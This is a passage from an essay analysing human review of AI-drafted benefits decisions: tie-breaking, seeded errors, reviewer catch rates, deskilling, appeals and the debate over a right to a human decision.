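Parallel judgement goes further, because the first officer never sees the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree. They used ten existing sets of decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and reoffending. They calculated what the procedure would have decided by combining the recorded answers of people who had worked without AI, and did not test it live.

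In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But it was worse when the AI was wrong. The next table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | People who saw the AI's advice | Tie-breakers who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose its answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

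People who had their own answer tended to keep it, which protected them from bad advice but also made them ignore good advice. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the tie-breakers did better overall by siding with it more readily. An agency that mainly wants to stop the AI's mistakes may do better with the other arrangement, in which an officer commits to a decision before seeing the AI's.

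The tie-breakers did badly when the AI was wrong because people and AI often find the same cases hard. A worked example shows how much this matters. If officers are right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the final decision is right with probability

*ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah.*

The terms cover the cases where the first officer and the AI are both right, where only the officer is right and the tie-breaker agrees with the officer, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with the AI. If officers are right 90% of the time and the AI is right 95% of the time, the procedure gives the right answer 98.1% of the time. In 10,000 claims, the procedure would make 190 errors, compared with 500 for the AI alone.

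If the same officers are right only half the time on the claims the AI gets wrong, they catch 125 of the AI's 500 errors and add about 59 of their own, which leaves 434. Most of the benefit is lost, even though the officers and the AI are each as accurate overall as before.

Tie-breaks add to the work. Berger and colleagues needed one in roughly a fifth to a half of cases, depending on the dataset. They suggest using the most skilled staff as tie-breakers, because tie-breakers see only disputed cases. The procedure also needs people who can do the task unaided. It did worse than advice with explanations in some tests on fake hotel reviews, where people working unaided were right 51% of the time.

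The AI shouldn't see the person's answer before giving its own. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which an AI gave its opinion on a patient either before or after seeing the clinician's. Researchers checked 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it worked independently and in 48% when it had seen them. A reviewer who takes such an AI's agreement as confirmation may only be seeing their own view repeated.

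### Rare errors and wandering attention

Airport screeners spend nearly all their time looking at bags with no weapon in them. Psychologists study this kind of work with visual search tasks, such as finding a letter T among many Ls. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

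*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. People became much more likely to answer that no target was there, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but showed no reliable loss of ability to tell a target from a non-target. Professionals did not differ detectably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be below 1.8.

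A benefits officer who expects nearly every draft to be right may similarly need more evidence before doubting one. This is reasonable because a slightly odd draft from an accurate system is usually right, but it becomes a problem when missing a wrong refusal does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

Boredom may also make reviewers miss errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays and asked them, after one in four searches, whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The evidence relies on people's own reports, and the researchers couldn't control whose mind wandered.

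If Dewis and colleagues are right, shorter batches and breaks should help, though they tested neither. Shorter batches would do less to change an officer's well-founded expectation that the next draft will be fine. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven other remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also produced more false alarms.

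#### Planting errors on purpose

Seeded errors, which are known errors planted among the cases under review, change how often reviewers expect to find an error. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets when 50 extra displays with a known target were mixed in with 250 ordinary ones and they were told afterwards where the known target was. Showing the extra displays in a single block worked about equally well. False alarms stayed rare, unlike in the earlier experiment.

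The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When the students looked for both Ts and Os, planting mostly one letter mainly helped them find that letter. If a council plants only duplicated bank accounts, its officers may therefore get better at spotting those but no better at noticing that a summary left out a claimant's letter.

Many countries already require something similar at airports. Software projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener when she has found it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must have more training. A council could adapt the idea as follows:

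1. Staff take closed claims whose correct outcome experienced officers have confirmed, and change the identifying details.
2. They write drafts with the kinds of mistake that the real AI makes, in similar proportions.
3. They add these drafts to the ordinary queue at irregular intervals.
4. The case system blocks the letters from going out, whatever the officer decides.
5. The officer soon learns whether he caught the mistake.

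Feedback should focus on the planted errors. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every search made the low-prevalence effect larger, probably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. Telling an officer after each approval that the draft was fine could have the same effect.

The more accurate the AI is, the more seeding changes the mix of drafts an officer sees. If ten drafts in 1,000 are wrong and the council adds 92 seeded errors, the share of wrong drafts in the queue rises from 1% to about 9%, and officers have 9% more drafts to review. None of these experiments involved letters or case files, so a council should check that its officers also catch a larger share of real errors.

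### Too many files and too little time

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or to concentrate on borderline marks. Others chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is understandable but a poor way to find errors.

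Selective review gives people fewer cases and more time for each. Suppose officers have 100 hours a month for 1,000 drafts, or six minutes per draft, and catch 40% of the errors. If they reviewed only 200 drafts, they would have half an hour for each and might catch 80% of the errors in them. Their catch rate across all drafts would be

*share of all errors in the selected drafts × catch rate in those drafts.*

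If the 200 drafts contain 70% of the errors, the officers catch 56% of all errors, a clear improvement. If the drafts contain 30%, the officers catch 24%, fewer than if they had hurried through everything. In this example, selective review catches more errors only if the chosen fifth of drafts contains more than half of them.

#### A trial with 106,000 women

Breast screening provides the best test of AI routing combined with human reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

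Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload, according to ecancer (January 2026).

This is strong evidence that an institution can use AI to direct human attention and get better results with less work. But every mammogram still went to at least one radiologist, so the trial tested when to use a second reader, not whether some cases can go unread. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings, which may explain part of the improvement. And a hospital eventually learns about many of the cancers it missed because the women return with symptoms, while a benefits agency may never hear again from someone it wrongly refused.

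#### The same rule, very different queues

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows how easily a change in a model's set-up can unintentionally alter which outputs go to a person for review. She had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the model saw examples or explained its reasoning. Accuracy was similar across the set-ups, at 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule that sent every output with a score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of the questions (about 11) under one set-up and 41.0% (about 490) under another.

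These were parliamentary questions, not people's claims, and no reviewer received them. The scores were also an imperfect measure of confidence, because Yorke took each one from a single point in the model's output, which under some set-ups could come before the final answer. AI confidence may still be useful for choosing cases, but her result shows that an agency can't carry a threshold from one set-up to another, and should recheck which cases reach its staff whenever a supplier changes the model or the prompt.

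The agency also needs to know which errors it is missing in the cases not selected for review. The EDPS recommends checking a representative sample, so that reviewers can notice if a system does worse for some groups, and checking more cases where risk is high or confidence is low. It points out that sampling after decisions take effect may find an error only after it has caused harm.

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong and let the person decide alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Hiding those answers reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians missed more of the conditions they were looking for. They may have assumed that no answer meant no problem, though the result doesn't establish this. An agency that hides uncertain outputs should at least tell staff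 not to make that assumption.

### Evidence and explanations

An officer can't check a savings total against bank statements he doesn't have. The call screeners in Allegheny County could correct faulty risk scores partly because they could open the county's own records. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that AI systems display the exact passages they used, separate evidence from inference, and point out conflicting sources. These recommendations are expert opinion, and the paper did not test them.

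The way evidence is displayed can affect whether a reviewer notices an error. If Mrs Pugh's refusal linked only to the two £9,000 balances, the links would seem to confirm the £18,000 total. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "legitimacy laundering", where citing documents makes a conclusion look supported when it isn't. A better screen would show the full statements side by side, so that the officer could see the matching account numbers. He would also need the rest of the file, because passages chosen by the AI can't show him what it overlooked. Reading all this would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

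Explanations are less reliable than documents for catching errors. The explanation "The claimant has two accounts containing £18,000, which is above the limit" accurately states the reason for the refusal, but the officer can't tell from it that there is only one account. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate.

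The EDPS also cites more encouraging experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. These results are compatible with the less encouraging ones if an explanation helps mainly when checking it is easier than redoing the task. In Mrs Pugh's case, the explanation "Account ending 4417 plus account ending 4417" would make the error obvious, while a fluent paragraph about savings rules would only make the refusal look more considered.

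Showing reviewers the AI's uncertainty can also lead them to override correct decisions. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists checked whether prescriptions had been filled correctly. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty were more likely to reject a correctly filled prescription that the AI had accepted than those who saw only its verdict or worked without AI. These mistaken rejections could outweigh any errors that seeing the uncertainty helps reviewers catch.

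### The price of disagreeing

Approving a draft letter may take one click, while changing it means rewriting it, giving a reason and perhaps finding a manager. Even a small difference in effort can affect what people do. Beck and colleagues found that participants rejected fewer emissions figures when they had to type in the right value for each one they rejected.

One remedy could be for an office to require reviewers to justify approvals as well as changes in their own words. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest this kind of justification for important decisions, but I know of no direct test of the requirement in casework. Beck's extra step reduced both good and bad rejections, so removing the imbalance would probably increase both kinds.

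One minute for each of 950 approvals adds up to nearly 16 hours a month, and officers will soon learn to paste in "evidence checked". A narrow question works better in principle. If the officer has to enter the last four digits of each account that counts towards the total, he has to open the statements, and in Mrs Pugh's case he would type the same digits twice.

Other people can also make it harder for reviewers to override the computer. In Poland's job centres, according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes to the computer's profiles because they feared scrutiny from above. The public may also react badly to overrides. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* reports an online experiment about lung scans in which 47.9% of participants followed the advice of a radiologist who was less concerned than the AI, compared with about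 63% when the radiologist agreed with the AI or worked without it. Participants were no less likely to follow a radiologist who was more concerned than the AI.

A benefits officer who pays a claim that the AI flagged is in a similar position to the less concerned radiologist. If the claim later proves to be fraudulent, the record will show that he overrode the flag. Managers can protect him by judging his decision on the evidence he had, and by checking a sample of decisions that agreed with the AI as strictly as those that overrode it. If they examine only the overrides, agreeing with the AI will always be safer for him, whatever discretion the policy gives him.

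### Skills that fade

Reviewers who rarely make decisions themselves may become worse at judging them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

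A fall of six percentage points within months is alarming, but this was an observational comparison, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. The doctors could also have kept their skills but looked less actively when the software was off, because they were used to it drawing their attention to suspicious areas. This would affect patients examined without AI in much the same way as a loss of skill.

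The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Nobody seems to know how much practice is enough for casework. If a council had officers decide 5% of its 1,000 monthly claims from the original documents, at half an hour each, this would take 25 hours a month. If it chose those claims at random and also ran the AI on them, it could compare the two sets of decisions and look for errors that its reviewers had been missing.

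Under parallel judgement, the first officer practises deciding unaided on every case. An officer who only approves drafts gets this practice only if someone schedules it.

### A second AI as checker

A second AI can check every draft cheaply and without getting bored, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. For 191 questions, or 16% of the total, all eight of Yorke's set-ups gave the same topic, which differed from the one the human coders chose. All eight used the same underlying model, so a checker from another company might share fewer of the first AI's mistakes, but an agency would have to test this.

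AI checkers are also poor at noticing omissions, as Fox and colleagues found in their August 2026 tests on clinical notes. They got better results by having the AI first list the facts in the conversation between doctor and patient, then look for each one in the note. Rewording the instructions or having several checkers vote didn't fix the problem.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this method. The better detector flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. The more cautious version flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. Suppose an office had 1,000 summaries, 50 of which left something out. At these rates, the better detector would find about 18 of the 50 and raise 59 false alarms, while the cautious one would find 12 and raise 26. Either could be worth having as an extra check, but most omissions would get past both. (Fox works for Composo, a company that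 evaluates AI applications, so an independent test would be useful.)

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three experiments in which people who always saw a second opinion relied less on wrong AI advice but also rejected more correct advice. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose whether to ask for another person's opinion, they sometimes relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice.

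### How to measure a reviewer

Most offices log which drafts their officers approved and which they changed. The log can't show how good the officers are, because it doesn't record which drafts were right. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, and each changes 49.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed (in the log) | 49 | 49 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 30 | 5 |
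| Right drafts spoiled | 19 | 44 |
| Errors after review | 39 | 89 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 10% |

Review reduces errors in Office A and nearly doubles them in Office B, but the two offices' logs are identical. An office can't tell which kind of reviewers it has without cases where it already knows the answer.

Seeded errors provide them. The number needed depends on the expected catch rate, *p*, and the acceptable margin of error, *m*. For 95% confidence it is approximately

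*n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m².*

With a catch rate of 40% and a margin of ten percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.01, or about 92 seeded errors. If officers catch 37 of the 92, the office can estimate its catch rate at 40%, with a range of roughly 30% to 50%. Halving the margin to five points takes four times as many errors, about 369. With 23 errors, the margin is 20 points.

The 92 seeded errors are enough to measure the office as a whole, but too few to rank individual officers, since ten officers would get only about nine each. The formula also treats every seeded error as an independent test, so if a few officers are much better than the rest, the true margin of error is wider than the calculated one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors caught, an office would need about 385 seeded errors before the change and another 385 after it.

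The result also applies only to the kinds of error the office planted. The office should therefore plant each kind in the proportion it finds in successful appeals and in randomly selected cases that are decided again, and report the catch rate for each kind separately.

Seeded errors can't be used to measure wrongful overrides, because every seeded draft is wrong. Estimating a 2% wrongful override rate to within one percentage point would take about 750 drafts that the office knows to be right. Rechecking only the drafts that officers changed would take less work, because every wrongful override is among them. In Office A, a second officer could decide those 49 claims again without seeing the AI's answer or the first officer's. If her decisions were reliable, she would find the 19 claims in which the first officer had changed a correct draft to a wrong one.

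## Should human review be required before a decision takes effect?

Suppose a council tests its officers by planting errors in the AI's draft decisions, and the officers miss most of them. One councillor wants to scrap the review because it costs money and catches little. Another wants officers to decide claims themselves before they see the AI's draft. A third says the main point of review is to give claimants like Mrs Pugh the human decision they are entitled to, not to catch errors. Better measurement wouldn't end this argument, because the councillors disagree about what review is for.

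### What public bodies owe the people they judge

Even if an officer and an AI made the same number of mistakes, many people would still want the officer to decide whether Mrs Pugh gets help with her rent. She could explain her savings to him, he could tell her why if he refused, and she would know who had made the decision. If the council owes her these things whether or not they improve accuracy, experiments that measure how many errors reviewers catch can't disprove that obligation.

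Laws in several parts of the world already recognize some form of a right to a human decision. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that barred officials from relying solely on automated profiling for certain decisions about people. Versions now exist in EU law, in China's 2021 data protection law and in an African Union convention that took effect in June 2023. Shany argues that the right is on its way to becoming a universal human right. He finds several moral reasons for it in the debates, including that people can't take part in an automated decision, that nobody is accountable for it, and that it replaces a person with their "data shadow". He also notes that some of the laws ban certain automated decisions, some let people opt out, and some only offer an appeal.

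The legal scholar Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that none of these reasons justifies a general right. He argues that a hearing can be humiliating, especially in a busy welfare office where a powerful stranger quickly judges the claimant and may simply dislike her. A machine might spare her that humiliation. Governments also often act without giving reasons (the US Supreme Court usually gives none when it declines to hear a case), and a human official's real reasons can be as hard to discover as an algorithm's. An official may choose to show mercy, but nobody has a right to it.

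Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that at least avoids flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards. He limits this right to decisions suited to machines, meaning frequent predictions that can draw on plenty of past data and require no moral judgement.

His critics mainly appeal to mercy. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that a humane legal system depends on mercy and that nobody can automate it, even in principle. Their argument rests on "role-reversibility", the idea that the judge could one day be in the defendant's position. In an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In *Role-Reversible Judgments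 and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of the aims it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those aims another way.

This debate matters more for criminal sentences than for savings limits. If Mrs Pugh really had £18,000, her officer normally couldn't award the claim out of mercy. But she has a simpler reason to want a hearing: the council has the facts wrong. Huq argues that human review adds little when the law fixes in advance which facts count, because nothing else the person raises can change the result. Mrs Pugh, though, is disputing a fact that does count, the amount she has saved, and she is a better source for it than the system is.

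A more serious problem for supporters of the right is that mandatory review often doesn't provide what they say people deserve. An officer who approves a drafted refusal has never heard from Mrs Pugh, and the reasons in the letter are the AI's. Nevada's appeals referees do hear the claimant, but they must give their own reasoning only when they disagree with the AI's draft. According to a description of the plan quoted in AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the state agency then investigates the discrepancy.

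If a council owes claimants a hearing and an official's own reasons, a rule should require both. For example, it could require the council to contact the claimant before a refusal takes effect and the officer to write the reasons. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers aims from accuracy to dignity and concludes that the right has "failed on all counts" and that the law should instead involve people "before, after, and above the loop".

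### How a review requirement can do harm

Green goes further and argues that requiring human oversight can leave people worse off than having no such rule. His argument has five steps.

1. Governments want to use algorithms that many people consider inaccurate, biased or inflexible. Lawmakers answer these worries by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm.
2. Overseeing an algorithm is harder than doing the original job. An agency buys the system because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.
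3. People do this badly in both directions. London police believed a live facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.
4. The requirement reassures everyone anyway, so agencies adopt systems that they should have fixed or abandoned.
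5. When someone gets hurt, the blame falls on the member of staff who approved the output, and not on the leaders who chose the system or the company that sold it.

Austria's public employment service illustrates the fourth step. It had an algorithm for sorting job seekers, which it praised as objective and precise. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

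Green illustrates the last step with the first known wrongful arrest in the United States from a faulty facial recognition match. Detroit police arrested a Black man, and all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer both faced discipline. Yet the chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, which would mean a detective had to reject 96 of every 100 matches. Green thinks the detective should have investigated more thoroughly but considers the chief and the companies more responsible for the arrest.

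*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term in its title for people in the detective's position, who have little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct gauge for the water in an important tank, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Another example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car, were switched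 off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that by the time the public heard about the overdoses, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports experimental support for her idea. Participants read about a team that shared responsibility for a decision, and they held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, although both teams did identical work. A benefits officer with six minutes per draft is in a similar position. If Mrs Pugh loses her home,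 the file will show that he approved the decision but not that a target limited him to six minutes.

Green's third step is too strong as a general rule. Allegheny County's screeners corrected many faulty scores, which Green acknowledges, and people working with AI identified birds better than people or AI did alone. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that people usually oversee AI badly unless they have their own evidence, enough time and the skill to do the task themselves. The fourth step is a claim about politics and is harder to test. Some agencies might drop a dubious system if they couldn't promise human review, but others might run it without review, as Australia did with Robodebt. The point about blame can also be taken too far. According to reports, Uber's backup driver may have been looking at her phone. Green accepts that staff should answer for their work to the extent that they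 could reasonably be expected to do it.

#### Justify the system, then seek approval

Green doesn't want to remove people and leave the algorithm in charge. He wants agencies to meet two conditions before they adopt it.

In the first stage, the agency publishes a written case for using the algorithm. It must show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", such as predictive policing, which he thinks governments should ban however accurate it is. It then considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm deserves trust:

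| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm involved only as far as research shows a benefit |
| Algorithm isn't trustworthy | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm involved only as far as research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

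If people and the algorithm work together, the agency also needs evidence that people can oversee it as planned. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public to find problems, then running experiments with the staff who will use the system, and monitoring it after launch. Applying the savings limit in Mrs Pugh's case takes little discretion, so her council could let the AI decide if it read bank statements reliably. A test of its reliability would have to include two statements from the same account.

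In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the case and can reject it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses each proposal at a public meeting.

This process would take time, and voters can reject good systems as well as bad ones. Huq recounts that in 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who took over from the tool found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Democratic approval gives residents a say in how their government treats them, but it doesn't ensure that they choose the more accurate method. The first stage helps because residents who can see the test results know what they would lose by rejecting a system.

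### Keeping AI as an aid and judging first

Having officers decide before they see the AI's output answers several of these objections. The officer does the job he trained for, and stays in practice, instead of doing the harder job of monitoring a machine. The reasons are his own, so he can explain them to Mrs Pugh. If he gets the decision wrong, it is fair to hold him responsible because he made it himself.

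The drawback of deciding each claim from the original documents is the staff time it takes. If an officer needs half an hour per claim, 1,000 claims a month take 500 hours, compared with 100 hours to review drafts at six minutes each. A council with only 250 hours a month would decide 500 claims and leave the other 500 waiting. After six months, 3,000 people would be in the queue, and some would be in rent arrears because of the delay rather than a wrong decision.

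Human judgement also varies from one person to the next. In 2005, the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory instead of binding. Huq cites studies showing that differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and almost doubled in some places. The guidelines were a simple formula, not AI, but the change shows how an office may lose consistency when it gives each official more freedom.

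An aid can also become the default without anyone deciding that it should. Spatola argues that time pressure, productivity targets and repeated experience of helpful outputs make it reasonable for individual staff to rely on the system. If officers record their own view first and find that the AI's answer matches theirs 97% of the time, a manager under pressure to clear the queue may well decide that the extra step wastes half an hour. Soon everyone would be opening the AI's answer first, even though it is still officially an aid. Software can prevent this by hiding the answer until the officer has entered a decision, but officers can still enter one carelessly.

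An AI aid can change how people think even when it only advises them. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to a defendant's risk, relative to other considerations, after they saw a risk score. He also finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* case, where the Wisconsin court accepted a risk score partly because the judge would have passed the same sentence without it. A score is worth showing only if it improves decisions, which it can do only by changing some of them, and the person is then no longer deciding quite independently.

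The council could save officers' time by having them judge first only where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose the AI proposes to refuse 200 of the 1,000 claims. If officers decided only those 200, they would know the AI had proposed refusing every one. The council could avoid this by mixing in 200 randomly chosen claims that the AI would award, without telling officers which were which. Deciding all 400 would take 200 of the council's 250 available hours, leaving 50 for disagreements. Everyone the AI would refuse would get an independent human decision, but the other 600 awards would go out unchecked.

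### Letting accurate systems decide, with an appeal

If an AI is more accurate than staff, and human reviewers would add more errors than they remove, making everyone wait for a worse decision is hard to justify. The council could let the system decide, explain each decision to the claimant, and offer a hearing with a person to anyone who disagrees. Staff would then spend their time on disputed cases. Instead of a six-minute review by an officer who never meets her, Mrs Pugh might get an hour with one who listens to her.

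In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on the fair procedures that American law calls due process. They want this right in addition to rules for the systems themselves.

Appeals only help people who use them. Huq, who opposes the right to a human decision, also doubts that a right of appeal would reach the right people. He describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. It took "one conscientious human being" to look into the result and find the error. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Some people who are wrongly refused, as Taylor was, will never appeal, while others will appeal against a correct refusal and win.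 He gives no data for this, but it fits the Robodebt pilots, in which only about 40% of the people the department contacted responded.

Take the council whose AI gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and suppose that 40 of these are wrong refusals and ten are wrong awards. If a quarter of the wrongly refused people appeal and 80% of them win, appeals correct eight errors and leave 42. This table compares that with the two groups of reviewers from the earlier example:

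| Safeguard | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who catch 60% of errors | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Officers who catch 10% of errors | 5 | 44 | 89 |
| Appeals by a quarter of the wrongly refused | 8 | 0 | 42 |

Appeals do almost as well as the good reviewers and far better than the bad ones, for much less work. They would do better than the good reviewers if more than about a third of the wrongly refused people appealed. But the zero is too low, since some people whom the council rightly refused would also win. The count also leaves out what happens while people wait. If Mrs Pugh's appeal takes 12 weeks and she should have been getting £110 a week, she will be £1,320 behind with her rent by the time she wins.

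A council can prevent some of this harm by delaying the decision's effect. If the decision is to stop an existing claimant's payments, the council can keep paying until the appeal deadline has passed or any appeal is over. A new applicant like Mrs Pugh has no payments to continue, so the council would have to pay her provisionally and try to recover the money if she lost.

Neither measure helps with errors that nobody reports. In the example, 30 wrongly refused people never appeal, and the ten people who got money by mistake have no reason to. Rechecking a random 100 of the 1,000 decisions would turn up about five of the 50 errors. That would correct few cases directly, but if two of the five involved a duplicated bank account, the council could fix the fault and reopen every similar refusal. Huq prefers this kind of audit to reviewing individual decisions, because improving the system helps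 everyone subject to its decisions. An individual complaint may be the first sign that an audit is needed, though, and Huq allows that individual reviews might help to find systemic problems.

### Does human involvement deserve the public's trust?

People generally prefer to have a human involved. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatment, but only one has doctors review each plan. It reports that a growing number of studies find people more comfortable with AI in high-stakes decisions when a human takes part. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* notes a related pattern: people tend to see human judges as fairer than AI ones, which some researchers call the "human-AI fairness gap".

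In-Mind lists several beliefs that could explain the preference. People may think that a human will prevent mistakes, consider their circumstances, explain the decision, listen to arguments against it, or take responsibility if it goes wrong. An agency can check whether each belief is true of its own reviewers. If officers catch 10% of errors, claimants who trust them to prevent mistakes are largely wrong, but they may still be right that an officer will listen and can change the decision, if the council gives officers the time and authority.

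Misplaced trust could also make appeals less effective. In the example, officers who catch 10% of the 40 wrong refusals correct four of them. Suppose the appeal rate among the other 36 people falls from 25% to 15% because some believe that someone has already checked their case carefully. Appeals would then correct about four more, for a total of about eight, the same number that appeals alone corrected without review. This effect is hypothetical, but researchers could test it by telling some people that an officer had approved their refusal and others that a computer had decided it.

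An agency that wants its claimants' trust to be justified could publish the share of wrong decisions its officers catch and say on each letter what the officer checked. The letter could say "An officer compared your bank statements with this decision", which someone can verify, instead of "a human reviewed this decision", which could describe a single click. Public acceptance may also be a poor basis for a permanent rule, because The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may in time demand decisions by AI.

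### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes would end if agencies collected the right data, while others would remain even if everyone agreed on the data.

| Dispute | What evidence could show | What people would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Does review improve decisions? | Catch rates and wrongful override rates | How many wrong awards are worth accepting to prevent one wrong refusal |
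| Are appeals enough? | How many wrongly refused people appeal, from rechecking random refusals | Whether it is fair to make the claimant find the council's mistake |
| Should people judge first? | How well staff decide without AI, and how long claimants wait | How much delay is acceptable in return for independent human judgement |
| Do review rules excuse bad systems? | Whether agencies that promise review adopt less accurate systems | Which uses are wrong even if the system is accurate |
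| Do claimants deserve a human decision? | Whether claimants feel that someone heard them | How many extra errors that is worth |

Asking two people what result would change their minds is a good way to find out which kind of disagreement they are having. Suppose a council discovers that its reviewers raise the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 89 a month. Someone who supports review because it catches errors should want to redesign or drop it. Someone who believes that claimants have a right to a human decision can consistently support keeping it, but has to accept 39 more wrong decisions a month, including some that refuse help to people who need it to pay their rent.

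If reviewers caught nearly every error and overturned almost no correct decisions, Green would have to give up his claim that people can't review decisions effectively. He would still oppose police facial recognition, because he thinks it violates civil liberties even when it identifies the right person.
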